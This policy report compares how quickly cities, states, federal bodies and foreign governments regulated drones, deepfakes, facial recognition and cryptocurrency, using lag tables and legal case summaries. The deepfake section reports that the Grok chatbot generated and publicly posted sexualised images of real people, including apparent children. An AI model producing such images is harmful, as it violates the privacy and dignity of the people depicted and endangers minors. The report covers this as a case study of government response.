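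Virginia acted first. Its General Assembly's *An Act to place a moratorium on the use of unmanned aircraft* (2013), approved on 3 April, barred state and local police and regulators from using drones until July 2015, except in emergencies such as searches for missing children. Idaho followed on 11 April with a law requiring police to get a warrant, according to UAS Vision's *American States with UAS Legislation*. The Virginia, Idaho, Florida and Tennessee laws all took effect on 1 July, according to the ACLU's chart of that year's bills.

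The number of states that passed drone laws in 2013 depends on what qualifies as a drone law. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks state bills, listed 16 new laws in 13 states, according to the California State Assembly's *Recent State Drone Legislation*. Four of those states, Hawaii, Maryland, Nevada and North Dakota, only approved money to attract the drone industry. The other nine imposed limits on drone use. The ACLU's year-end review counted eight, apparently because it left out North Carolina's moratorium on drones flown by state and local officials.

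Six of the nine states required police to get a warrant before using a drone to gather evidence, with exceptions for emergencies. Illinois also made police delete most of what they recorded within 30 days, and Tennessee required them to delete footage of bystanders within 24 hours. Texas instead listed 19 lawful uses of drones and created two crimes for capturing or sharing images unlawfully. The ACLU complained that the Texas law did little to restrain police.

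These laws came early because legislators were looking ahead. In mid-2014 the whole country had only about 300 active authorisations for drones flown by public agencies, including federal ones. Requiring a warrant was also easier than the FAA's task. States already regulate their own police, and a warrant law raises no engineering questions, whereas the FAA had to decide how an aircraft with nobody on board could avoid a collision. Virginia's lead of more than three years over Part 107 is therefore weak evidence of which level of government works faster.

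More states followed. Kitch's *Snapshot* counted at least 41 states that had adopted drone laws or regulations, 27 of them with privacy provisions. A later National Conference of State Legislatures summary, reproduced in *Current Unmanned Aircraft State Law Landscape* by the university research centre ASSURE, counted at least 44 states with laws since 2013. Both totals probably include states that only funded the industry. By June 2026, 23 states had enacted new drone laws that year, according to Stateside's *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (2026).

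### Where local power stops

By April 2017, 135 localities in 31 states had also passed drone rules, according to *Making Rules* (Werfelman, 2017). Many of these rules governed where drones could fly, which came close to the FAA's authority over airspace. Newton, Massachusetts, required owners to register drones with the city and restricted low flights over private land. A resident who flew drones sued, and in *Singer v. Newton* a federal judge struck down both provisions because they conflicted with federal law.

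Some state laws may also conflict with federal control of airspace. Oregon lets landowners sue someone who flies a drone less than 400 feet above their property after being told not to, but the federal Part 107 rules allow flights at those heights. The boundary between state and federal authority was unclear enough that Congress ordered the Government Accountability Office to study it, which led to *Current Drone Legal Issues* (2020). State laws on warrants and police records are less open to this kind of challenge because they regulate only how officials use drones.

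States also have to wait for Washington when they want to stop drones. Federal law gave state and local police no authority to counter a drone that posed a threat until Congress passed the Safer Skies Act in December 2025. Six months later, Stateside reported, police were still waiting for the federal regulations on training and equipment, while states hosting World Cup matches hurried through their own laws.

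### Which government was first

The FAA's pace was a choice as well as a consequence of the technology, since some foreign regulators moved faster. Australia had rules for unmanned aircraft before camera drones went on sale to consumers, and France had national rules while the FAA was still approving operators one at a time. Japan restricted flights after someone landed a drone on the roof of the prime minister's office. The European Union later replaced its members' separate rules with common ones.

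Within the United States, which government acted first depends on the issue. Virginia was the first state to limit police drones, and the FAA was the first to make hobbyists register. Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to write rules for commercial flights, and the FAA issued them in 2016.

Start dates are hard to choose here because hobbyists flew radio-controlled aircraft for decades before anyone called them drones. The table counts from 2010, when the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a camera quadcopter that people steered with a phone. The alarm date is June 2013, when the FAA issued its penalty against the commercial operator. The table doesn't use the 2006 crash of an American border-patrol drone near a house in Arizona because that was a large government aircraft. The alarm over privacy came before June 2013, since Virginia had already passed its law. Virginia's ban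 came into force 17 months after the 2012 act, which the ACLU saw as the background to the state bills.

The 2012 act put no duties on people who fly drones, but the table includes it because a court enforced its ban on new model-aircraft rules against the FAA. The table again gives a range when a date is known only to the year. When only the earliest or latest possible date of a rule is known, the table gives that limit.

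| Level | First binding rule | In force | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | First of 135 local rules | By April 2017 | At most 87 | At most 46 |
| First state | Virginia's ban on police drones | July 2013 | 31–42 | 1 |
| Median state | 25th and 26th state laws | 2014 or later | At least 37 | At least 7 |
| Federal agencies, hobby drones | Registration | December 2015 | 60–71 | 30 |
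| Federal agencies, commercial flights | Part 107 | August 2016 | 68–79 | 38 |
| Congress | 2012 act, binding the FAA | February 2012 | 14–25 | −16 |

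## Deepfakes: early state laws, a federal law after seven years

Nobody needs a government's permission to make a deepfake, so, as with ride-hailing, people could use the technology before governments made rules for it. The name comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. The technology site Motherboard reported on them that December. People made the videos by feeding hundreds or thousands of images of a face to a neural network, software modelled loosely on the brain, until it could redraw that face in other footage. In January 2018 a free program called FakeApp let people do this without writing code.

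The alarm date, December 2017, therefore comes a month before the release date, January 2018, and the two clocks give almost the same answer.

### Three states in 2019, then a lull

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state deepfake laws, all in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 state bills. Virginia extended its ban on sharing nude pictures without consent to cover fake ones, starting in July 2019. Texas made it a crime, starting that September, to publish a deceptive deepfake video of a candidate in the 30 days before an election. California passed one law on sexual deepfakes and one on election material in October, both effective in January 2020.

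Virginia acted 18 months after release, less than half the 38 months California took to regulate Uber, but few states followed quickly. After California, no state passed an election deepfake law until Minnesota and Washington did in May 2023, according to the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for these laws. Michigan became the fifth state that November. Sixteen more passed their first such law in 2024, and Montana became the 25th state in May 2025, almost six years after Texas passed the first. The median state regulated ride-hailing within 18 months of the first statute, Colorado's.

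The lull probably reflects a change in the technology. A convincing fake took some skill and patience in 2019, but by 2023 anyone could make one by typing a description into an image generator. Measured from August 2022, when the free image generator Stable Diffusion came out, the median state's lag on election deepfakes is 33 months instead of 88. The 88-month figure follows the definition used throughout this report, but it includes several years when legislators had few incidents in their own states to react to.

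### Intimate images and election material

In 2024, 22 states passed laws on AI-made child abuse or intimate imagery, and 17 passed laws on AI in political advertising, according to a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). By July 2026, 48 states had a law on sexual deepfakes and 33 had passed one on political deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). States enacted 87% of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later.

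The median state also acted sooner on intimate images than on elections. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, 32 states had laws on sexual deepfakes in January 2025, and 21 had laws on election deepfakes. Six months later the figures were 45 and 28.

The total of 48 combines laws against images of children with laws against images of adults. Ryan counted 36 states with both kinds. Public Citizen counts the two separately. When Oklahoma passed its law, Public Citizen reported that two thirds of the states protected the general public from intimate deepfakes and another four protected only minors.

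Party control seems to have mattered little. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 174 state laws since 2019. States where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers passed 80 of them, and states where Democrats held all three passed 69.

Laws against intimate deepfakes were easier to write than laws against election deepfakes because most states already banned revenge pornography. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that many states extended those bans to AI-made pictures. States had no similar statute to extend to election deepfakes, and a law against those restricts political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind.

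### Election laws that did not last

Massachusetts passed an election deepfake law on 20 November 2024, two weeks after the general election, and the law expired on 1 February 2025. Most tallies include it as a state response, although it never covered a general election.

California's governor signed two more election laws on 17 September 2024. One of them, AB 2839, banned people from maliciously distributing deceptive election material from 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued the same day. On 2 October Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law had been fully in force for 15 days. He struck it down in August 2025.

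The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes. That month, Mendez ruled that the state could not enforce it against X or the video site Rumble because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The state has appealed. Kohls's lawyers filed their answer in March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

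Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's 2024 election deepfake law on 30 January 2026, three days before it would have applied to that year's campaign, even though it allowed deepfakes of candidates that carried a prominent disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces her reasoning. States may punish false speech such as fraud and defamation, but those offences typically require actual harm, and Hawaii's law punished speech that only risked harming a candidate. The law therefore had to be the least restrictive way to protect elections. Park found that Hawaii had less restrictive options, such as answering false videos with true information, teaching voters to recognise fakes, and using its existing defamation law. She also found the wording too vague. Most states with election deepfake laws rely on similar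 disclaimers, so the ruling is a bad sign for them, though a district court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It is still in force, but no court has yet decided whether it violates the First Amendment. A federal appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026 because the state legislator who asked had waited 16 months to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate challenge by X, a judge ruled in December 2025 that the company lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, as FindLaw reported.

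These failures barely change the lag for the median state. Without Massachusetts and Hawaii, the 25th and 26th states to pass election laws were Pennsylvania and Rhode Island in July 2025, instead of Montana and Nevada in May and June. The lag could change more if higher courts adopt the reasoning in the California and Hawaii rulings, or if Congress bars states from regulating AI, as some of its members have proposed.

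### Congress and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senators considered their first deepfake bills in 2018, before any state had passed a law. In December 2019 Congress used the annual defence act to order intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, and a year later it told federal science agencies to support research on detecting them. Neither measure imposed a duty on anyone who made or hosted a deepfake.

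Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 88 months after FakeApp's release. The bill became law no more than 17 months after its introduction, so most of the seven years passed before it was introduced.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The ban took effect immediately. Platforms that host users' posts had a year to set up a way for victims to report images, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove a reported image within 48 hours. The Act leaves state laws on intimate images in place.

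The federal law also does not cover election deepfakes. In June 2026, federal law still did not regulate AI-made political advertisements, according to the legal alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission, however, responded quickly to one election deepfake by applying existing law. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and less than three weeks later the commission ruled that its limits on automated calls covered AI voices.

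The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duties, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, about a week before the deadline. The day after the deadline, it warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they appeared to be breaking the law. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088 (FTC (2026)). In September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored them. It does not appear to have sued or fined any company under the Act by late November 2026.

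Prosecutors could act sooner because the criminal part of the Act had no grace period and needed no new reporting system. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had announced two arrests under the Act by mid-June, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that the department seized the sites that same month.

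### Other countries

South Korea made it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes in June 2020, almost five years before the United States had a federal law. China's first binding rule, part of a regulation on online audio and video, took effect in January 2020, only six months after Virginia's, and required people to label deepfakes. China's better-known "deep synthesis" rules, adopted in 2022 and in force from January 2023, require companies to label AI-made media and verify their users' identities.

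The United Kingdom made sharing sexual deepfakes an offence in England and Wales from January 2024. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but under the original timetable this duty was to apply from August 2026. A separate EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime.

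China probably acted quickly in part because its ministries can issue binding regulations without a vote in a legislature, and no court will strike those regulations down for restricting political speech.

### One incident everywhere: Grok in January 2026

Around New Year 2026, X users found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs, including children, and post the results publicly, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn on the blog Techdirt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because the images appeared everywhere at once, every government has the same alarm date, which allows a cleaner comparison between countries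 than Uber did. The table counts days from 1 January 2026.

| Government | Action | Date in 2026 | Days | Existing or new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok temporarily | 10 January | 9 | Existing |
| United Kingdom | Regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X | 12 January | 11 | Existing |
| California | Attorney general opened an investigation of xAI | 14 January | 13 | Existing |
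| European Union | Commission opened formal proceedings against X | 26 January | 25 | Existing |
| United Kingdom | Offence of creating sexual deepfakes took effect | 6 February | 36 | Passed in 2025 |
| Minnesota | Enacted a ban on AI nudification | 7 May | 126 | New |
| United States | Platform removal duties took effect | 19 May | 138 | Passed in 2025 |
| Minnesota | Ban took effect | 1 August | 212 | New |

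Every government that acted in January used powers it already had, but three of the four actions were only investigations. Only Indonesia's block, which Malaysia copied a day later, immediately affected users.

Britain could respond quickly to the Grok scandal because Parliament had already passed the offence of creating sexual deepfakes in 2025, and ministers only had to bring it into force. In the United States, Congress had set the date a year earlier, so the American figure of 138 days does not measure a response to Grok.

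Minnesota passed the clearest new law, which applies to the companies whose products make the images, while most state laws apply to the people who share them. The legislature passed it by 197 votes to 1. The bill dates from the 2025 session, before the scandal, so 126 days understates how long the state worked on it. The EU has also reportedly added a ban on nudifying apps to its AI Act, starting in December 2026, but the source, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), is a technology vendor and not a strong source for a legal date.

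On 27 July xAI sued to stop Minnesota's law, and a federal judge refused to suspend it on 31 July and again on 4 September. He wrote that a company which truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. Much the same reasoning had saved Minnesota's election law. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. The main dispute is still open, and one of the quickest laws on AI image generators could also be one of the shortest-lived. Masnick, who condemns both Grok and the nudifying apps, argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

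The table below again gives times in months, counted from December 2017 (alarm) and January 2018 (release). It leaves out cities because criminal and election law are mostly state matters. For the median state, it gives enactment dates because effective dates vary.

| Level | First binding rule | In force | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state, intimate images | Virginia | July 2019 | 18 | 19 |
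| First state, elections | Texas | September 2019 | 20 | 21 |
| Median state, intimate images | 25th and 26th state laws | By January 2025 (enacted) | At most 84 | At most 85 |
| Median state, elections | 25th and 26th state laws | May and June 2025 (enacted) | 88–89 | 89–90 |
| Federal agencies | None | – | More than 105 | More than 105 |
| Congress, intimate images | TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | May 2025 | 88 | 89 |
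| Congress, intimate images | TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | May 2026 | 100 | 101 |
| Congress, elections | None | – | More than 105 | More than 105 |
| China | Labelling rule for online video | January 2020 | 24 | 25 |
| South Korea | Sexual deepfake offence | June 2020 | 29 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | Offence of sharing sexual deepfakes | January 2024 | 72 | 73 |
| European Union | AI Act disclosure duty | August 2026 (original timetable) | 103 | 104 |

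## Facial recognition: a law before the technology spread, then local bans and reversals

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, measures features such as the distance between the eyes and the outline of the jaw, and turns the measurements into a numerical template, or faceprint, that it can compare with stored ones. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), written for the trade group's members, distinguishes three uses. Verification checks a person against one stored image, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification checks whether a face appears in a database, such as a watchlist of wanted people. Investigation gives a detective a list of the stored faces most similar to a suspect's.

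### Three possible start dates

Facial recognition improved gradually, so no single date marks its arrival. In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl and compared the faces with photographs of known criminals. They later tried the software on the city's streets and stopped in 2003, having made no arrests with it.

Ordinary people mostly encountered facial recognition in photo software. This report uses December 2010 as the release date, when Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' pictures, although a few photo programs had sorted pictures by face slightly earlier. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, the rate at which the best software failed to find the right face in a large database fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018.

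The alarm date is January 2020, when The New York Times reported that the start-up Clearview AI had copied about three billion photographs from websites and was selling police a tool to search them. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams the same month. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, calls Williams the first person known to have gone to jail because of a facial recognition error. Several governments had acted before the alarm date, so their lags are negative.

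The choice of starting date matters most for Illinois. Its law on biometric data (body measurements that identify a person) took effect in October 2008, 93 months after the Tampa trial, 26 months before Facebook's feature and 135 months before the Clearview report.

### How Illinois came to act first

The company that worried Illinois legislators, Pay By Touch, let shoppers pay by scanning a finger rather than a face. It ran trials in the state's grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. It went bankrupt in 2007 and stopped its service in March 2008, and a California court then approved the sale of its customer database. Representative Kathleen Ryg told the Illinois House that thousands of customers were wondering what would become of their data, according to *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, a paper by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. The House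 passed the bill 113 to 0 on 30 May, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy, and Littler found no debate in the transcript.

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* requires a company to tell people in writing why it is collecting their biometric data and for how long, and to get their written consent. The company may not sell the data and must delete them within three years of its last contact with the person. Anyone whose data a company mishandles can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of "hand or face geometry". It exempts state and local agencies and their contractors, so it does not restrict the police.

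Illinois was therefore responding to fingerprint payments, and it acted quickly, seven months after Pay By Touch shut down. The law covered faces before facial recognition spread as a side effect of its definition. The drafters regulated taking body measurements without consent, rather than a particular machine, and included faces on the list. If they had listed only fingerprints, Facebook could have launched its feature in Illinois without breaking the Act.

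A law passed early may not restrain anyone right away. People rarely used the Act until 2015, when lawyers filed the first few class actions. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let people sue over a violation without showing further injury, and the number of cases rose sharply. Biometric Update's *BIPA one step closer to seeing its first major change* counts more than 2,000 suits since 2018. Facebook settled one for $650 million, about ten years after it introduced its facial recognition feature, and soon afterwards announced that it would stop using the technology. TikTok settled another for $92 million, according to Business Law Today's *Facial Recognition*.

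In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a company breaks the law each time it scans someone. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 working days could claim 500 violations, worth $500,000 at the lower rate. The legislature overturned that reading in 2024, so the same employee now has one claim worth $1,000. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to pending suits, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

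Littler, which represents employers, argues that the Act has cost employers enormous sums while protecting employees from little or no harm. Littler sets aside the legislature's main reason for acting, which was that people cannot replace a stolen fingerprint as they can a stolen card number. But it has a point about the legislature's speed. Nobody in the House asked how the damages would add up, and legislators took 16 years to settle the question.

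The Act still applies to new products. On 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end a suit over the faceprints that Apple's Photos app makes, holding that Apple still controls them when they are stored encrypted in its cloud (Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). A federal appeals court also threw out Clearview's settlement, which would have given the people in its database a stake in the company's future value instead of cash (Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed*, reported in July). The judges objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had first agreed to such meagre benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

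Most other states with biometric privacy laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, which avoids mass litigation but can still be expensive for companies. Google and Meta have each paid Texas $1.4 billion over their handling of people's data, according to WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*. By August 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws on biometric data, two short of half the states (Michigan Public (2025)).

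### City bans and state limits on police

Cities were the first to impose the strictest rules on police use of facial recognition. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using the technology. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June and Oakland in July, according to *State Facial Recognition Policy*, published by the privacy group EPIC. Boston, Portland and Minneapolis later passed bans.

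Few cities seem to have adopted limits on facial recognition between May 2021 and December 2025. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021) put the number of cities with limits at nearly two dozen in May 2021, and the Security Industry Association counted 23 local jurisdictions in December 2025. The two counts may use different criteria.

States started earlier with weaker rules. The first came in 2017, when Oregon barred police from using the software on body-camera footage, according to Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Five states had body-camera bans by the end of 2019. On 31 March 2020 Washington's governor signed the first state law to sharply restrict police use, according to The Star's *Washington State signs facial recognition curbs into law* (2020). The law took effect in July 2021. Vermont barred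 most police use in 2020, and Virginia and Maine passed strict laws in 2021. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first states to require a warrant. Maryland's 2024 law lets police use the software only for serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants when police have used it.

The most common rule, which seven states have, is that police cannot arrest someone based only on a match. This protection is fairly weak because police can use a match to pick someone for a photo lineup and then treat a witness's choice as separate evidence. A 2024 settlement with Williams sets stricter rules for Detroit police, who must find other evidence before putting a matched person in a lineup and may not tell the witness about the match.

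By the end of 2024, 15 states limited police use of facial recognition in some way. *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, still gives 15 in 2026 and describes the other 35 as having no clear statewide standards. The Security Industry Association counted 13 in December 2025. New Jersey's limit comes from a 2023 court ruling that defendants must be told of any facial recognition search, so legislatures have acted in only 14 of the 15 states. All these counts are well below 25, half the states, so the median lag is known only to exceed 191 months from release.

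Some states are still considering legislation. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) describes New Jersey bills that would require the attorney general to study police use and recommend a policy, which police would not have to follow. In New York, four bills to ban various uses are pending, according to the campaign group Ban the Scan.

Bills to restrict facial recognition failed in at least 17 states in 2020 and 2021, according to the trade magazine SDM. Ten of those states are now among Laperruque's 15. Some, including Colorado, Montana and Maryland, passed narrower laws after rejecting broader bills, so a failed ban can be an early step towards regulation.

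Courts may act where legislatures do not. Kentucky is among the 17 states but not the 15. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge there refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for check fraud after a false match. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). Seven states have a similar rule in statute. This is an early trial-court ruling, and Osorio still has to prove his case.

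### Laws that governments undid

A Virginia law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. A new law replaced the ban a year later. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the replacement as mostly subjective guidelines that allow broad use. Laperruque rates the new law more favourably, placing Virginia in his strongest group of states because the software must meet accuracy standards and police cannot arrest anyone on a match alone.

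California let its rule lapse. In October 2019, its legislators passed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, which took effect in January 2020 and expired in January 2023. A temporary ban was a reasonable way to gain time while the software was improving so fast, but the legislature did not write a permanent rule in those three years and has not replaced the moratorium since. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed much of it again in July 2022.

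Laws that governments later undid, such as Virginia's and California's, should still count when measuring speed, because undoing a law doesn't change how long the government took to respond. The number of states with a rule in force and how long each rule lasted are more useful for judging how well people are protected. At least 16 states have limited police use at some point, and 15 do now. Virginia counts as one state in both totals, so neither reflects its change from a near-ban to conditions. Bans seem more likely to be undone than conditions, because they take away a tool police value, and a single crime that the software might have solved gives police an argument for repeal.

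### Washington: bills, policies and one pharmacy chain

Congress has not passed a statute limiting facial recognition, despite repeated attempts. Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2020, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2020). Her office announced the bill again in June 2021 and March 2023.

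Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a ban on federal use of facial recognition in September 2026 (IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026)). The bill would let federal agencies run biometric systems only with Congress's explicit permission (Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026)). This goes much further than the warrant rules that Republican-led Montana and Utah adopted, which may be why the ban has never come close to passing. A narrower bill from February 2026 would stop only the immigration agencies, ICE and CBP, from using the technology.

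Federal agencies follow their own policies, which they can change without public debate. ICE's policy prohibits identifying people from live body-camera video, but according to the Reason Foundation, the agency can still search the footage once officers have uploaded it. EPIC (2026) reports that ICE does not let people opt out of face scans and keeps the data for 15 years. State limits do not apply to federal officers, so in a joint operation local police may be barred from using the software while federal agents beside them use it.

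In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable safeguards. Staff had followed or accused customers whom the software wrongly flagged as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices, so the order binds only Rite Aid.

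### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since 2 February 2025. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A national law must authorize the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand except in emergencies. The Act also bans building face databases by copying images indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. The EU's general data protection law had already prohibited companies, since May 2018, from identifying people by their biometric data without explicit consent or another listed justification. That law counts as the EU's first response to facial recognition if the Illinois Act counts as a response.

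China's facial recognition rules took effect in June 2025. They forbid businesses to make a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would work, and they require organisations that hold face data on 100,000 or more people to register with regulators. China's 2021 personal information law already allowed identification cameras in public places only where public security required them, an exception that gives the police broad discretion.

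Britain has a court ruling on police use of live facial recognition but no specific statute. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because their policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police forces rewrote their policies and kept using the technology. The government opened a consultation in December 2025, and on 4 November 2026 it promised a specific law, a watchdog and a legal code for police, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). That was 75 months after the ruling, and by then the Home Office had paid to triple the number of vans with live cameras.

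The table gives months from all three start dates.

| Level | First binding rule | In force | Months from Tampa trial (January 2001) | Months from release (December 2010) | Months from alarm (January 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, companies | Biometric Information Privacy Act | October 2008 | 93 | −26 | −135 |
| First state, police | Oregon's body-camera limit | 2017 | 192–203 | 73–84 | −36 to −25 |
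| Cities | San Francisco's ban | May 2019 (passed) | 220 | 101 | −8 |
| Median state, police | Not reached | – | More than 310 | More than 191 | More than 82 |
| Federal agencies | None limiting use | – | More than 310 | More than 191 | More than 82 |
| Congress | None limiting use | – | More than 310 | More than 191 | More than 82 |
| European Union, biometric data | Data protection law | May 2018 | 208 | 89 | −20 |
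| European Union, live police use | AI Act prohibition | February 2025 | 289 | 170 | 61 |
| China, public cameras | Personal information law | November 2021 | 250 | 131 | 22 |
| China, dedicated measures | Facial recognition measures | June 2025 | 293 | 174 | 65 |
| United Kingdom, police | None | – | More than 310 | More than 191 | More than 82 |

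## Cryptocurrency: a federal agency ahead of the states

Bitcoin is digital money tracked by a network of computers rather than a bank. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released the software in January 2009, the release date used here. Bitcoins had almost no market value for the first year. Websites for trading them for dollars opened in 2010. One of these, Mt. Gox, started that July and soon became the largest.

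The alarm date is June 2011, when the website Gawker described Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoins, and two senators asked the Justice Department to shut it down. Counting from July 2010 instead of January 2009 would shorten every lag from release by 18 months but would not change the order of the governments.

A bureau of the federal Treasury was the first American government body to tell cryptocurrency businesses what they had to do, more than two years before any state had its own rule in force.

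### How a money-transfer rule came to cover Bitcoin

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, is the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law against money laundering. Under its regulations, firms that move money for other people must register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. On 18 March 2013, after questions from financial institutions, police and other regulators, FinCEN issued guidance on how these duties applied to virtual currency.

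FinCEN (2013) defined three roles. Users, who obtain virtual currency to buy things, have no duties. Exchangers are in business to swap virtual currency for ordinary money or another virtual currency. Administrators issue a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators that accept and pass on virtual currency, or buy and sell it, generally count as money transmitters. Bitcoin has no administrator, so the duties fell mainly on the exchanges.

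FinCEN could do this because a regulation it had revised in July 2011 defines money transmitters to include businesses that accept and send on currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency". The rules for dealers in foreign exchange did not apply, because such dealers have to swap the currencies of two countries and Bitcoin was no country's legal tender. The rules on prepaid access, which cover products such as prepaid cards, did not cover Bitcoin either, because they applied only to real currencies. Without the words about substitutes, FinCEN would probably have needed a new regulation.

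Texas law used a narrower definition. In April 2014 the state's banking department concluded that selling bitcoins directly for dollars was not money transmission under that law, because bitcoins did not meet its definition of money.

The guidance had practical effects within weeks. In May 2013 federal agents seized an account belonging to a Mt. Gox subsidiary, alleging that it had moved money without registering, and Mt. Gox registered in June. Two years later FinCEN fined Ripple Labs $700,000, its first penalty against a virtual currency exchanger. The bureau could also correct its guidance with little effort. The 2013 guidance classed people who created bitcoins with their own computers, known as miners, as money transmitters if they sold the coins for dollars. In January 2014 FinCEN ruled that miners who sold coins on their own behalf were not money transmitters.

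FinCEN's response was not especially fast. It published the guidance 21 months after Silk Road became national news, using a definition that had been in print for 20 months.

### What the guidance left out

Mullan (2014) points out in *FIN-2013-G001* that the guidance explained only how FinCEN classified businesses under the Bank Secrecy Act and FinCEN's own regulations. The Act exists to help the government trace money. A registered exchange did not have to hold capital against losses, keep its customers' coins separate from its own or show an inspector that it still had them.

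Registering with FinCEN did not protect Mt. Gox's customers. The exchange filed for bankruptcy in Tokyo in February 2014, eight months after it registered. It had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, worth nearly half a billion dollars, though it later found 200,000 of them.

FinCEN's approach also depended on judges agreeing that existing legal terms covered cryptocurrency. In 2014 a federal judge in New York accepted that bitcoins were money under the law against unlicensed money transmitters. In 2016 a Florida judge threw out state charges against a man who had sold bitcoins to an undercover detective, partly because she did not think they were money. An appeals court reinstated the charges in 2019.

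### New York's BitLicense

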